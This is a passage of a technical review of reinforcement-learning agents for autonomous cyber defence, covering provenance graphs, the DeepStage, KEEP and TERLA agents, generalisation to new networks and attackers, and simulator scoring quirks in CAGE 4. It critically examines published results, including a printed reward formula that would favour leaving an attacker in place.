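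In the office example, a provenance graph could distinguish the two logins that look alike in an attack graph. An analyst who traced the attacker's file server connection backwards would reach the malicious program, the script that started it and the bookkeeper's attachment. Tracing the administrator's own login would lead back to a tool the administrator had opened.

The edges can link unrelated events. If a browser stays open all day, reads hundreds of pages and saves dozens of files, the graph has a path from each page to every file saved after it, even though each file came from only one page. The graph can also miss a real connection. If the attacker sends the stolen password to an outside server and uses it a week later to log in from another country, the graph has no path from the theft to the login, because the password travelled through machines that the firm doesn't monitor.

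### Recorded dependence is not causal inference

An edge in these graphs, which researchers call causal, means only that one thing started, wrote, read or contacted another. Causal inference is about what would happen if somebody intervened. Hammar and colleagues write an intervention with the operator "do", which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it.

In this invented example, a firm has records of 100 intrusions. Its staff usually isolated severely compromised machines and left mildly compromised ones connected.

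| Compromise | Machine isolated | Machine left connected |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (50 cases) | 28 thefts in 40 cases | 9 thefts in 10 cases |
| Mild (50 cases) | 1 theft in 10 cases | 8 thefts in 40 cases |
| All | 29 thefts in 50 cases (58%) | 17 thefts in 50 cases (34%) |

Theft was more common after isolation, but only because staff isolated the worst cases. If severity is the only thing that affected both the staff's choice and the outcome, isolating every machine would give

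P(theft | do(isolate)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%,

and leaving every machine connected would give 55%. Isolation therefore helps, although the raw totals suggest the opposite. A provenance graph could show how each theft happened, but it contains neither of these two probabilities.

Some defending agents use causal inference. The C-POMCP planner of Hammar and colleagues uses a causal model of CAGE 2 to narrow its search. *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence* (Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) combines a causal model of the reward with a modified PPO agent in Yawning Titan. Across all scenarios, this agent won 40% more games than an agent without a model and 17% more than one with a neural-network model. These agents had no record of processes and files to work from.

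Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learned a causal model from past telemetry and used it to restrict the agent's actions. The agent must go through certain evidence-gathering steps before doing anything disruptive. On a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best of three earlier methods. That rate measures how well the system recognises attacks and is little evidence of whether its responses stop them. Learning causes from past telemetry is also risky, since Hammar and colleagues proved that observations alone don't determine the effects of a defender's actions in CAGE 2.

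An agent that learns by trial and error avoids part of this problem because it chooses its own actions and observes the results. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* names the order of events and the ability to act as the two most powerful sources of information about causes. DeepStage has both. It learns the effect of isolating a machine only by trying it in training, while the provenance graph helps it recognise its current situation.

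### From five minutes of logs to a stage belief

StageFinder builds one graph for every 300 seconds of activity. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe its type, its user's rights, its time and the words in its command or file name. Each edge has numbers for the kind of event, its frequency and the amount of data involved. A graph network then updates the nodes in layers. In each layer, node i receives

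hᵢ′ = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/c) Wᵣ [hⱼ, eᵢⱼ] ),

where hⱼ is the list for a neighbour j, eᵢⱼ is the list for the edge between them, and Wᵣ is a table of learned weights for edges of type r. The constant c keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

StageFinder has three such layers, so information can travel along three edges. That is just enough for information about the PowerShell process at the start of the chain to reach the running payload. A longer chain, such as the one from the bookkeeper's attachment to the file server, is too long for three layers to cover. StageFinder then condenses all the nodes into one list of numbers, the embedding.

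An LSTM reads the embeddings in order and returns the stage belief, a probability for each of the six stages and for no attack. Phan and Bauschert first trained it on a large unlabelled dataset to predict the next embedding, then on a smaller labelled one to predict the stage. Both datasets came from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

The training sequences were at most 30 windows long, or two and a half hours. In the office, a week, or 2,016 windows, passes between the first infection and the theft of the administrator's credential. The LSTM can keep information for longer than its training sequences, but this training didn't reward it for doing so. The provenance graph doesn't cover the whole week either, because StageFinder builds a new one for each window.

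### Does StageFinder's lead grow with the stages?

StageFinder recognises attack stages but takes no action. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of its stage labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Phan and Bauschert compared it with their own versions of two earlier methods: Cyberian, which uses an LSTM on events from individual machines, and NetGuardian, which uses a separate classifier for each stage. The spreads are standard deviations over five splits of the data.

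| Stage | Cyberian | NetGuardian | StageFinder | Lead over Cyberian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Initial compromise | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Lateral movement | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.10 |
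| Command and control | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.10 |

The lead over Cyberian grows from 0.06 at reconnaissance to 0.10 at exfiltration. That would fit causal context mattering more in later stages, but the growth of 0.04 could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.03 if the scores vary independently. The lead over NetGuardian stays between 0.03 and 0.05 at all six stages.

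The comparison with Cyberian is also uneven, because Phan and Bauschert gave their version no network alerts and didn't train it on the large unlabelled dataset. Command-and-control and exfiltration both involve traffic to outside servers, so a method without network alerts would probably do worse at those stages even if provenance added nothing. They also write that they rebuilt Cyberian "under the same architecture". If that includes the graph network, both methods had a provenance graph and the comparison doesn't test provenance.

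Program names may explain part of StageFinder's success. Its input includes words from commands, and Phan and Bauschert list the remote-administration tool PsExec as typical of lateral movement. A model that had learned to associate "psexec" with lateral movement could label many windows from that stage correctly without using the graph's edges.

Phan and Bauschert state that they fine-tuned StageFinder on one DARPA exercise, Engagement 5, and tested it on others, but they label both results tables "Engagement 5", so it is unclear how new the test data were to the model. None of the three methods uses an attack graph, so even results on unseen data would show only how well provenance helps a program identify the attack stage.

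### Agents that act on provenance

Researchers combined provenance with reinforcement learning before DeepStage. *Slot* (2024) used both to detect APTs, and in *SR2APT*, Shen, Perigo and Curry (2023) trained an agent to respond to them. Their graph network labels pieces of a provenance graph as benign or with an attack stage, and it was right 94% of the time on partly synthetic logs. A second program, trained with deep reinforcement learning, uses the labels to choose a response. It earned more reward than two fixed rules, with the reward accounting for both the attacks prevented and the legitimate work interrupted. Shen and colleagues didn't compare it with an attack-graph agent.

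In SR2APT, the component that chooses the response receives only the labels, so it cannot distinguish two intrusions with the same sequence of labels. DeepStage's agent instead receives a 128-number embedding of the graph, the stage belief and its own previous action every 300 seconds. A second LSTM combines these with information it has kept from earlier steps. Phan and colleagues call the result a belief state, but it is a learned memory, not a set of probabilities over possible true states. Their table of training settings omits this LSTM and lists only the embedding and the stage belief as the policy network's input. If the table is right, the policy's only memory is whatever the stage belief retains.

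DeepStage's master policy picks monitoring, access control, containment or remediation, and a sub-policy then picks an action from that category. The 29 actions include rotating credentials, ending sessions and locking accounts, so DeepStage can at least learn to respond to a stolen password, which a CAGE 2 agent cannot do. Each action carries a penalty, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.90 for restoring a machine to an earlier snapshot. Several actions apply to a "suspect host", but Phan and colleagues don't explain how the agent decides which host that is.

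*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), a later paper by the same group, describes a program that turns DeepStage's output into written incident reports. In its illustration, which is close to the office example, a script on a workstation reads the system's password file, and a remote-execution tool then uses an administrator's login on a database server. The stage belief is 0.78 for lateral movement and at most 0.06 for any other stage. DeepStage isolates the workstation from the network.

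The choice is reasonable but incomplete, because the attacker has already run commands on the database server and still has the password. A human analyst resets the credentials afterwards. The stage belief can't represent a stolen password, because its seven entries are all stages. The graph records the theft as an edge from the script to the password file, but the agent would have to learn to detect that edge from the 128 numbers in the embedding.

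In the illustration, the theft occurs at 10:32:15 and the login at 10:33:02, 47 seconds later. With five-minute windows, both events would probably arrive in the same graph. The agent would then learn that the theft came first, but too late to act before the login.

### A lead of the same size at every stage

Phan and colleagues compared DeepStage with the attack-graph agent of Le and colleagues. *DeepXplain*, a follow-up by Phan and Bauschert (2026), gives the scores for each stage.

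| Stage | Attack-graph agent (F1) | DeepStage (F1) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Initial compromise | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Lateral movement | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Command and control | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Exfiltration | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.887 | 0.159 |

The attack-graph agent scores about the same early and late in the attack, averaging 0.727 over the first three stages and 0.730 over the last three. Its best score is for command and control. These results do not support Phan and Bauschert's statement that its performance "degrades in later stages of the attack". DeepStage's lead over the attack-graph agent stays between 0.15 and 0.17. The share of that agent's errors that DeepStage removes also shows no trend, at 64% for reconnaissance and 61% for exfiltration.

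DeepStage's lead is just as large in reconnaissance as in lateral movement, where a provenance graph should help the most. The reconnaissance result is the hardest to explain by causal context, because an attacker scanning from outside has not yet started any process or touched any file on the firm's machines, so the graph adds little to the network alerts. Much of the lead probably comes from something that helps equally at every stage.

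Phan and Bauschert also report a "responsiveness" score for successive steps of an attack. At step 3, DeepStage scored 0.80 and the attack-graph agent 0.42. By step 5 the scores were 0.93 and 0.60, and they then levelled off at 0.97 and 0.71. The attack-graph agent did worst early in the attack, and the gap between the two agents shrank from 0.38 to 0.26 as the attack went on.

Neither work explains when a response counts as correct for the F1 score. This matters because F1 normally scores labels, and the attack-graph agent doesn't label stages. The late-stage scores may also come from different attacks for each agent. Phan and Bauschert count an episode as a success if the agent keeps the attacker from critical stages such as command and control or exfiltration. DeepStage succeeded in 84.7% of episodes and the attack-graph agent in 68.5%. If the late-stage scores come from the same episodes,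 they cover only the attacks each agent failed to stop, which were 15.3% for DeepStage and 31.5% for the attack-graph agent. The attacks that got past DeepStage may be unusually hard, in which case the table understates its late-stage lead.

### How much of the lead comes from the state?

Phan and colleagues also tested a version called DeepStage-Unaware. They changed only the reward, setting all the stage weights to 1. Despite its name, the agent still receives the stage belief as well as the provenance embedding.

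This version makes it possible to split the lead roughly in two.

| | Average F1 | Security gain at half the maximum spending |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-graph agent | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| DeepStage without stage weights | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| DeepStage | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Changing the reward weights but not the state accounts for 0.09 of the 0.16 lead in F1 and 0.11 of the 0.22 lead in security gain. Security gain is a normalised score that compares the agents at the same spending on responses.

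The other half of the lead, 0.07 in F1, is the gap between the attack-graph agent and DeepStage without stage weights. These two agents have different states, but they also learn from different rewards, and one has 29 actions while the other has eleven. An agent that can end sessions and lock accounts might stop more attacks than one that can't, even if both had the same attack graph. The richer state may therefore account for all of the gap, none of it, or more than all of it if one of the other differences lowered DeepStage's score.

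DeepXplain adds to the evidence that training objectives matter. It keeps DeepStage's state and actions, but rewards the agent for basing its choices on the parts of the graph that best explain the estimated stage. Average F1 rose to 0.915 and the share of attacks stopped to 89.6%. Across the three versions with the same state, average F1 ranges from 0.80 to 0.915, a wider gap than the 0.07 between the weakest of them and the attack-graph agent.

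All of these results come from one small testbed of six Ubuntu machines and an attacking machine. The attacks are random variants of ten scripts for the tool Caldera. Phan and Bauschert report averages over ten runs but do not give the spread for any score. If each agent had faced 100 independent attacks, the 4.9-point gap in attacks stopped between DeepStage and DeepXplain would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it could be due to chance. The 16-point gap between DeepStage and the attack-graph agent would be much harder to attribute to chance. Variants of the same script are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

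### The reward as printed

The reward weights deserve a closer look because they seem to account for so much of the result. At stage k, the reward for one step is

R = αₖ × S − βₖ × 0.1 × C(a).

S is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the attacker advances. C(a) is the cost of the action. The cost weight β rises with the security weight α, whereas Phan and colleagues describe β as falling.

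The ratio of the two weights sets the balance between security and the penalties for the agent's actions. Returning to an earlier snapshot carries the largest penalty. The last column gives the smallest increase in the chance of pushing the attacker back, rather than just holding it, that would justify this action within a single step.

| Stage | α | β | α / β | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
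| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 16% |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Lateral movement | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Command and control | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 19% |
| Exfiltration | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 18% |

The agent has almost exactly the same reason to take drastic action during reconnaissance as during exfiltration. If β had fallen to 0.5 at exfiltration, the required increase there would be only 4.5%. In the unweighted version, where all weights are 1, the required increase is 18% at every stage.

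The problem is bigger over a longer horizon, where the agent earns more by keeping the attacker at exfiltration than by driving the attacker out. An attacker who stays at exfiltration earns the agent 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 per step before costs, while a clean network, where α is 0.3, earns it only 0.15. With 50 steps left and no discounting, holding the attacker at exfiltration is worth 50 points. Driving the attacker out at once is worth 2.0 points for the first step and 0.15 for each of the other 49, or about 9.4 in total. Pushing the attacker back one stage at a time also earns more than a complete eviction in the first step, with 7.1 points over six steps compared with 2.75.

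An agent that maximised this reward would let the thief stay. Phan and colleagues also list rescaling rewards to between −1 and 1, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each step of equally long episodes, wouldn't change the best policy.

The penalty weight is zero when the network is clean, so the agent is not penalised for isolating or restoring healthy machines when there is no attack. In the office, it could shut down the file server on any day without an attack and would receive no penalty. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, penalised their agent for the disruption caused by responding to false alerts.

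The implementation may well differ from the printed formula. DeepStage stopped most attacks, which is hard to explain if its reward favours an attacker at exfiltration. The unweighted version also did worse than DeepStage, even though the printed weights give it a better incentive. That version earns 0.5 per step whether the network is clean or an attacker is held at any stage, plus a bonus for pushing the attacker back. Perhaps episodes ended when the attacker reached exfiltration, or the code used other weights. The agent may also have had too little training to discover that it could earn more by letting the attacker reach exfiltration.

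### How long did the training take?

The reported amount of training is hard to explain. Phan and colleagues give 2,000 episodes of 50 to 100 steps, with 300 seconds per step. That is 100,000 to 200,000 steps, which would take one agent on one testbed 347 to 694 days in real time. They mention "emulated time", so the clock may have run faster than real time, but they don't explain how or describe any parallel copies of the testbed. Speeding up the clock would not make real machines produce logs any faster, so it would change the timing of the events that DeepStage is supposed to learn from.

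At 4,096 steps per batch, PPO would have updated the policy only 24 to 48 times in the whole training run. Phan and colleagues report a stable policy after about 900 episodes, which would be 11 to 22 updates. Le and Stadler used 400 updates, with batches more than twice as large, for a simulated network that reports two fields per machine. A pretrained stage estimator helps DeepStage, but learning to choose well among 29 actions in so few updates would still be remarkable.

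### An ablation that would settle it

DeepStage's testbed already has most of what a fair comparison needs. The researchers would train three agents with the same reward, PPO settings, attacks and 29 actions, and change only the state.

- **Attack-graph agent:** receives a MulVAL graph whose risk values change with the same alerts and logs that the other agents use.
- **Provenance agent:** receives the provenance graph, as DeepStage does now.
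- **Scrambled-graph agent:** receives the same processes, files and alerts as the provenance agent, but with the edges reconnected at random.

The scrambled graph tests whether causal links help beyond the extra detail that comes with them. If the agent that receives it stops as many attacks as the provenance agent, knowing which programs ran was enough and the links between them added nothing. Each agent would need a stage estimator trained on its own kind of graph. The researchers would also train all three agents without the LSTMs, because an attack-graph agent with memory might perform almost as well as the provenance agent.

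To compare stages fairly, the researchers could save the testbed's state at the start of each stage and start every agent from the same saved states. A good defender would then face as many late-stage attacks as a poor one. The late-stage claim would hold if the provenance agent's lead over the attack-graph agent were larger from the late starting points than from the early ones.

Such a test needs many episodes because it measures how much one agent's lead over the other changes between two starting points, which is a difference between two differences. If the agents stop about 80% of attacks, detecting a 5-point growth in the lead at two standard errors takes about 1,000 episodes per agent at each starting point, or about 4,000 in total. At 50 to 100 steps per episode, these would take one testbed two to four years. Scoring only the ten steps after each saved point would cut this to about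 140 days, or two weeks on ten copies of the testbed, not counting training.

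## Does the agent still work on a new network or against a new attacker?

DeepStage trained on a network of six machines against variants of ten attack scripts. Real networks regularly gain and lose machines, and attackers may use methods the scripts don't cover. An agent that needs weeks of retraining after each change is of little use.

### Why a list of machines ties the agent to one network

The CAGE 2 observation is a list of 52 bits. The first four always describe the same machine, the next four describe another, and so on. A standard policy network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about one workstation doesn't carry over to another. The same is true of its outputs, because each of the 145 actions except Monitor and Sleep applies to one particular machine.

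The small office also has 13 machines. If a software update swaps the positions of Workstation 4 and the file server in the list, an alert on the workstation arrives in the file server's position, and the agent responds as it would for the file server. If the firm buys an eleventh workstation, the agent needs 56 input bits and 156 actions, and it has no weights for the added inputs and actions. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) consider reserving empty positions for future machines unlikely to work, because the same position would stand for different things in different networks.

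In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which introduced KEEP, King, Bowman and Huang tested how reordering the machines in an agent's input affects its score. One of their agents joined its information about the machines in a fixed order. When they shuffled that order in CAGE 2, its average score fell to −1,950.72, almost as bad as choosing actions at random. The scores of two agents that didn't rely on a fixed order changed by less than 2%.

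Shuffling is a clean test because the network itself stays the same. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) similarly tests attacking agents by changing only the machines' addresses, and notes that only some studies isolate a single change.

### Choosing among any number of machines

A graph network like KEEP's applies the same weights to every machine and condenses machine i and its neighbours into a list of numbers, zᵢ. A further shared function turns zᵢ into a score s(i, a) for each action a on that machine. The probability of choosing action a on machine i is then

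exp(s(i, a)) / Σⱼ Σ_b exp(s(j, b)),

where the sums cover every action b on every machine j. A new machine adds terms to the sums but needs no new weights.

This formula works for any number of machines, but the probabilities it produces depend on that number. Suppose that Restore is the only action, one infected machine has a score of 3 and every clean machine has a score of 0. With 13 machines, the agent restores the infected one with probability 63%. With 100 machines and the same scores, the probability falls to 17%. Always taking the highest-scoring action would avoid this, but many agents sample from the probabilities.

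A graph network with two layers also gives each machine information only about machines up to two connections away. It may score an infected workstation highly without accounting for the attacker having reached a server farther away. KEEP therefore adds a summary of the whole network to each machine's list. King and colleagues compute the summary as an average or a maximum over the machines, because a sum can cause problems on networks much larger than the training network.

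Attention lets a neural network learn how much weight to give each neighbour. If a file server has ten neighbours and one contains a malicious file, a plain average gives that neighbour a weight of 10%, whereas attention can give it most of the weight. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) applies attention to CAGE 2. The agent receives each machine's subnet and number of open ports, whether the machine holds malicious files, and the number of connections between machines. It scores Monitor and Sleep, the actions that concern the whole network, by adding up one score from each machine. Those sums grow with the number of machines, so the balance between acting and waiting may shift on a larger network.

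The entity-based agent of Symes Thompson and colleagues does not need a map of the network's connections. It treats the network as an unordered list of machines, encodes each with the same weights and applies attention between every pair of machines. It then selects machine i with probability proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d), where q is a query vector, kᵢ is the machine's key vector and d is the dimension of both vectors. A separate output selects the action.

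TERLA, short for Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents, avoids the choice among machines altogether. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, condense the network into 70 numbers, from which the policy chooses one of five actions:

- do nothing
- check the least compromised machine for malware
- remove malicious software from the most compromised machine
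- rebuild the most compromised machine
- put a decoy on the most compromised machine.

A fixed rule chooses the target from the alerts. It ranks machines with both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection as most compromised, and breaks ties by taking the first machine in the list. If Workstation 4 and the file server had the same alerts, TERLA couldn't learn to save the file server first.

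### Results on other networks

King and colleagues trained each agent on one random network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. A perfect score is 1.

| Agent | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph network, fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph network, any order | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| The same with a network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

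Using a graph network isn't enough to make an agent work on a new network if the agent then puts the machines in a fixed order. The agents that accept any order did best when they trained on a 40-machine network, which King and colleagues attribute to the more varied situations in a larger network. The agents trained on only one network of each size, so the result may also depend on the particular network used. The 40-machine agent with the summary stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 machines and then declined. The simpler one scored slightly lower on small networks but declined more slowly.

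In CAGE 2, this flexibility made scores modestly worse on the original network. King and colleagues added up the average scores for two attackers and three episode lengths. The agent with the summary totalled −60.14, compared with −57.30 for the fixed-order graph agent and −54.57 for Cardiff, so its penalties were 5% and 10% larger. Adding or removing one machine made little difference to its performance. Adding eight workstations made the network much harder to defend, partly because the attacker had more to attack.

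Sandoval and colleagues trained their agent on one version of CAGE 2 and tested it on versions with more or fewer user workstations. Its median scores were close to those of agents trained on each version, but some versions had more very bad episodes, in which the attacker disrupted the operational server. The tests used only the Meander attacker and 30-step episodes, and every version kept the three subnets, so the results may not apply to a network where two subnets have been merged.

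The entity-based agents lost almost no average score when tested on networks of a different size from those they trained on. On 10-machine networks in Yawning Titan, agents trained on networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines averaged 93.8, 93.8 and 92.8 out of 100. However, the agent trained on 40-machine networks scored only 16.1 in its worst episode, compared with 91.0 for the agent trained on 10-machine networks.

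This was an easy test of generalisation because the agent could see without error which machines the attacker held, and restoring them carried no penalty. A score of 93.8 on ten machines means the attacker held about 0.6 machines on average. Restoring every compromised machine is a good rule on a network of any size, and the agent may have learned little more than that.

The results for TERLA come from CAGE 4, where five defenders protect segments of different sizes. Dudman and Bull ran 100 episodes for each design.

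| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,650 |
| PPO with TERLA's training rewards | −6,300 |
| Standard PPO | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five segments | −2,048 |

The 52-point gap between standard PPO and separate TERLA agents is well within the noise, but the single agent's lead is not. The single agent learned from all five segments, so it had more experience. Dudman and Bull tested it on the segments it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would do on an unfamiliar network. All these scores are far below KEEP's −193.68 in the same challenge.

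A policy that can run on any network can still lose behaviour its designers wanted. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) extended CAGE 2 to networks of 16 to 61 machines. Using the reward to train agents to respect extra priorities failed on the larger networks, but adjusting a trained agent's choices while it ran still worked.

### Switching the attacker

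McFadden and colleagues kept the network fixed in MiniCAGE, the faster version of CAGE 2, and changed the attacker. The rows show which attacker each defender trained against.

| Training attacker | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist's penalty was more than five times as large against Meander as against B-line. An agent trained on both attackers was penalised less against Meander than the specialist was, but did much worse against B-line. McFadden and colleagues write that mixed training also gave the best results against a mixture of the two attackers. However, the mixed agent's 95% confidence interval there (−65.8 to −54.7) lies entirely inside the B-line specialist's (−70.5 to −52.3), so the data show no difference between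 them.

Even a simple change to an attacker can make a trained agent perform much worse. King and colleagues created slower versions of B-line and Meander that do nothing in about half of their turns. In the worst case, the Cardiff agent's penalty grew to about 21 times its usual size. Cardiff misidentified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong specialist. King and colleagues' own agent performed about as well as before or better.

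The paper credits the graph network for the agent's success, but this test used the fixed-order version of the agent, which failed when the machines were shuffled. The agent had also trained as a single policy against both attackers, so it had no separate specialist policies to mix up. That alone could explain why it did well.

McFadden and colleagues also changed who moves first in each step, which a real network never fixes.

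| Order in training | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The score of the agent trained to move first fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the order was reversed. The rules of CAGE 2 may explain the drop. A defender who moves first can use Remove after an exploit, before the attacker escalates to root. If the attacker moves first, the escalation comes before the Remove, which then fails. An agent trained with the attacker moving first has to find responses that work despite the delay, and these also work when the defender moves first.

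The agent trained only with the attacker going first, which is the harder case, did better than the agent trained on random orders, even when the test order was random. Their confidence intervals don't overlap.

### An attacker with different priorities

Rice and colleagues kept the actions of CAGE 4's standard attacker but changed how often it chooses each one, so that it gains root faster and concentrates on doing damage. On a machine where it has root but hasn't finished exploring, the new attacker explores 5% of the time, down from 50%, and otherwise disrupts operations or degrades services. It also returns more often to machines it already controls.

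KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both scores became about six times as negative, although the attacker had no new abilities.

These figures overstate how much the defenders failed to generalise. An attacker that does more damage on each compromised machine would raise the penalty for any defender, including one trained against that attacker. Scoring a defender retrained against the new attacker would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

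A hand-written attacker may also miss a defender's worst weakness. In *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a language model used the results of earlier attempts to learn how to plan simulated attacks. Its attacks worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%.

### When the attacker gains new abilities

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new actions. One floods a machine's services to distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

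Nobody had written a script for using these actions, so an attacking agent had to learn how to use them. Its reward came from a behaviour tree, a structure that breaks a goal into ordered sub-goals, such as reaching the enterprise subnet and then the operational server. Potteiger and colleagues found that, with both new actions, the attacker disrupted that server in 67% of steps against Cardiff and 63% against KEEP. An attacker trained on the challenge's ordinary reward disrupted it in only 24% and 15% of steps. A defender can therefore look robust because the attacker in the test was poorly trained.

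Even without the new actions, the learned attacker disrupted the server in 66% of steps against Cardiff, which had completely stopped both scripted attackers. It never succeeded against KEEP without those actions.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mix of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

| New actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
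|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining removed most of the loss and made KEEP only slightly worse against the old attackers. But the test used the same learned attacker that KEEP had just trained against. An APT would adapt to the new defence, so the learned attacker would need to retrain too, and the two sides might have to repeat this many times.

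### Better information or more varied training?

An agent that fails because the order or number of machines changes needs a different form of state. The fixed-list agent of Symes Thompson and colleagues struggled even when it trained on a new random network in every episode, because its inputs kept changing their meaning. The entity-based agent learned well.

Against a new attacker, the agent may lack a fact, such as which script the attacker is following or who moves first. The experiments of McFadden and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much knowing each fact would improve the score. An agent told who moves first could use the specialist trained for that order, for an average score of −16.5 over the two orders. The agent trained with the attacker first scored −18.3 on random orders without being told. Knowing the order would add only about 2 points, so the drop to −72.7 was almost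 entirely a failure of training.

The same calculation for the attacker's identity gives a larger figure, 20 points. The two specialists average −40.0 against their own attackers, while the agent trained on both scored −60.2 against the mixture. More training might close this gap. King and colleagues trained a single CAGE 2 policy on both attackers for 10 million steps, and it averaged −15.6 over the two in 100-step episodes. Foley and colleagues' best specialists averaged −15.3. The comparison is loose because the simulators and policy networks differ, but it suggests that a well-trained agent gains little from being told which of these two scripted attackers it faces.

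Adding a field to the agent's state doesn't help if its value never changes in training. For example, a field might be 1 when the attacker holds the administrator's credential and 0 otherwise. Each training update changes the weights on an input in proportion to that input's value. If no training attacker ever steals a credential, the input is always 0 and its weights keep their random starting values. The first real theft would then have an arbitrary effect on the agent's choice of action. The agent needs the field, training attackers who steal credentials, and an action that locks the account.

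Retraining cut KEEP's penalty against the stealthy exploit from 757.5 to 55.2, although the defender still detected only one in ten of these exploits, so missing information does not fully explain the original penalty. The attacker still disrupted the operational server in 8% of steps, the only case in which the retrained KEEP did not stop it completely. A better sensor might help with the remaining attacks. Comparing that sensor with further training at the same detection rate would show whether the agent lacked information or practice.

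## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Most of the results so far are simulator scores, which also depend on the simulator's rules and on chance. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues examined both effects in CAGE 4. They focused on KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which later studies usually use as baselines because other researchers can run them. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the original challenge, and none of the four teams above it released its code.

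### Orders to a busy agent

In CAGE 4, Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and Analyse and decoys take two each. Under the instructions, agents should wait until an action finishes before starting another. The simulator discards any order sent to a busy agent, returns no error, and records that the agent slept. The challenge's maintainers confirmed in 2024 that they had intended this.

The simulator also subtracts one point from the team's score for every Restore an agent orders, whether or not the order runs. The reward tables in the instructions don't list this penalty. If an agent orders a Restore in five successive steps, the team therefore loses 5 points for rebuilding one machine.

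An agent could avoid these penalties if its state included a busy flag, a single bit that shows whether its last action is still running. The documented observation leaves this flag out, so KEEP and H-MARL Expert rely on added code. H-MARL Expert's code allows only Sleep while an agent is busy, and KEEP's code doesn't query the policy until the agent is free.

Rice and colleagues switched off these checks without retraining either defender, and ran 100 episodes against the standard attacker.

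| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores ordered while busy, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes, so the network was equally well defended. The whole loss in score came from penalties for actions that were ordered but never ran. For KEEP, extra penalties for Restore account for 103.45 points of the loss, and the small remainder is within the noise.

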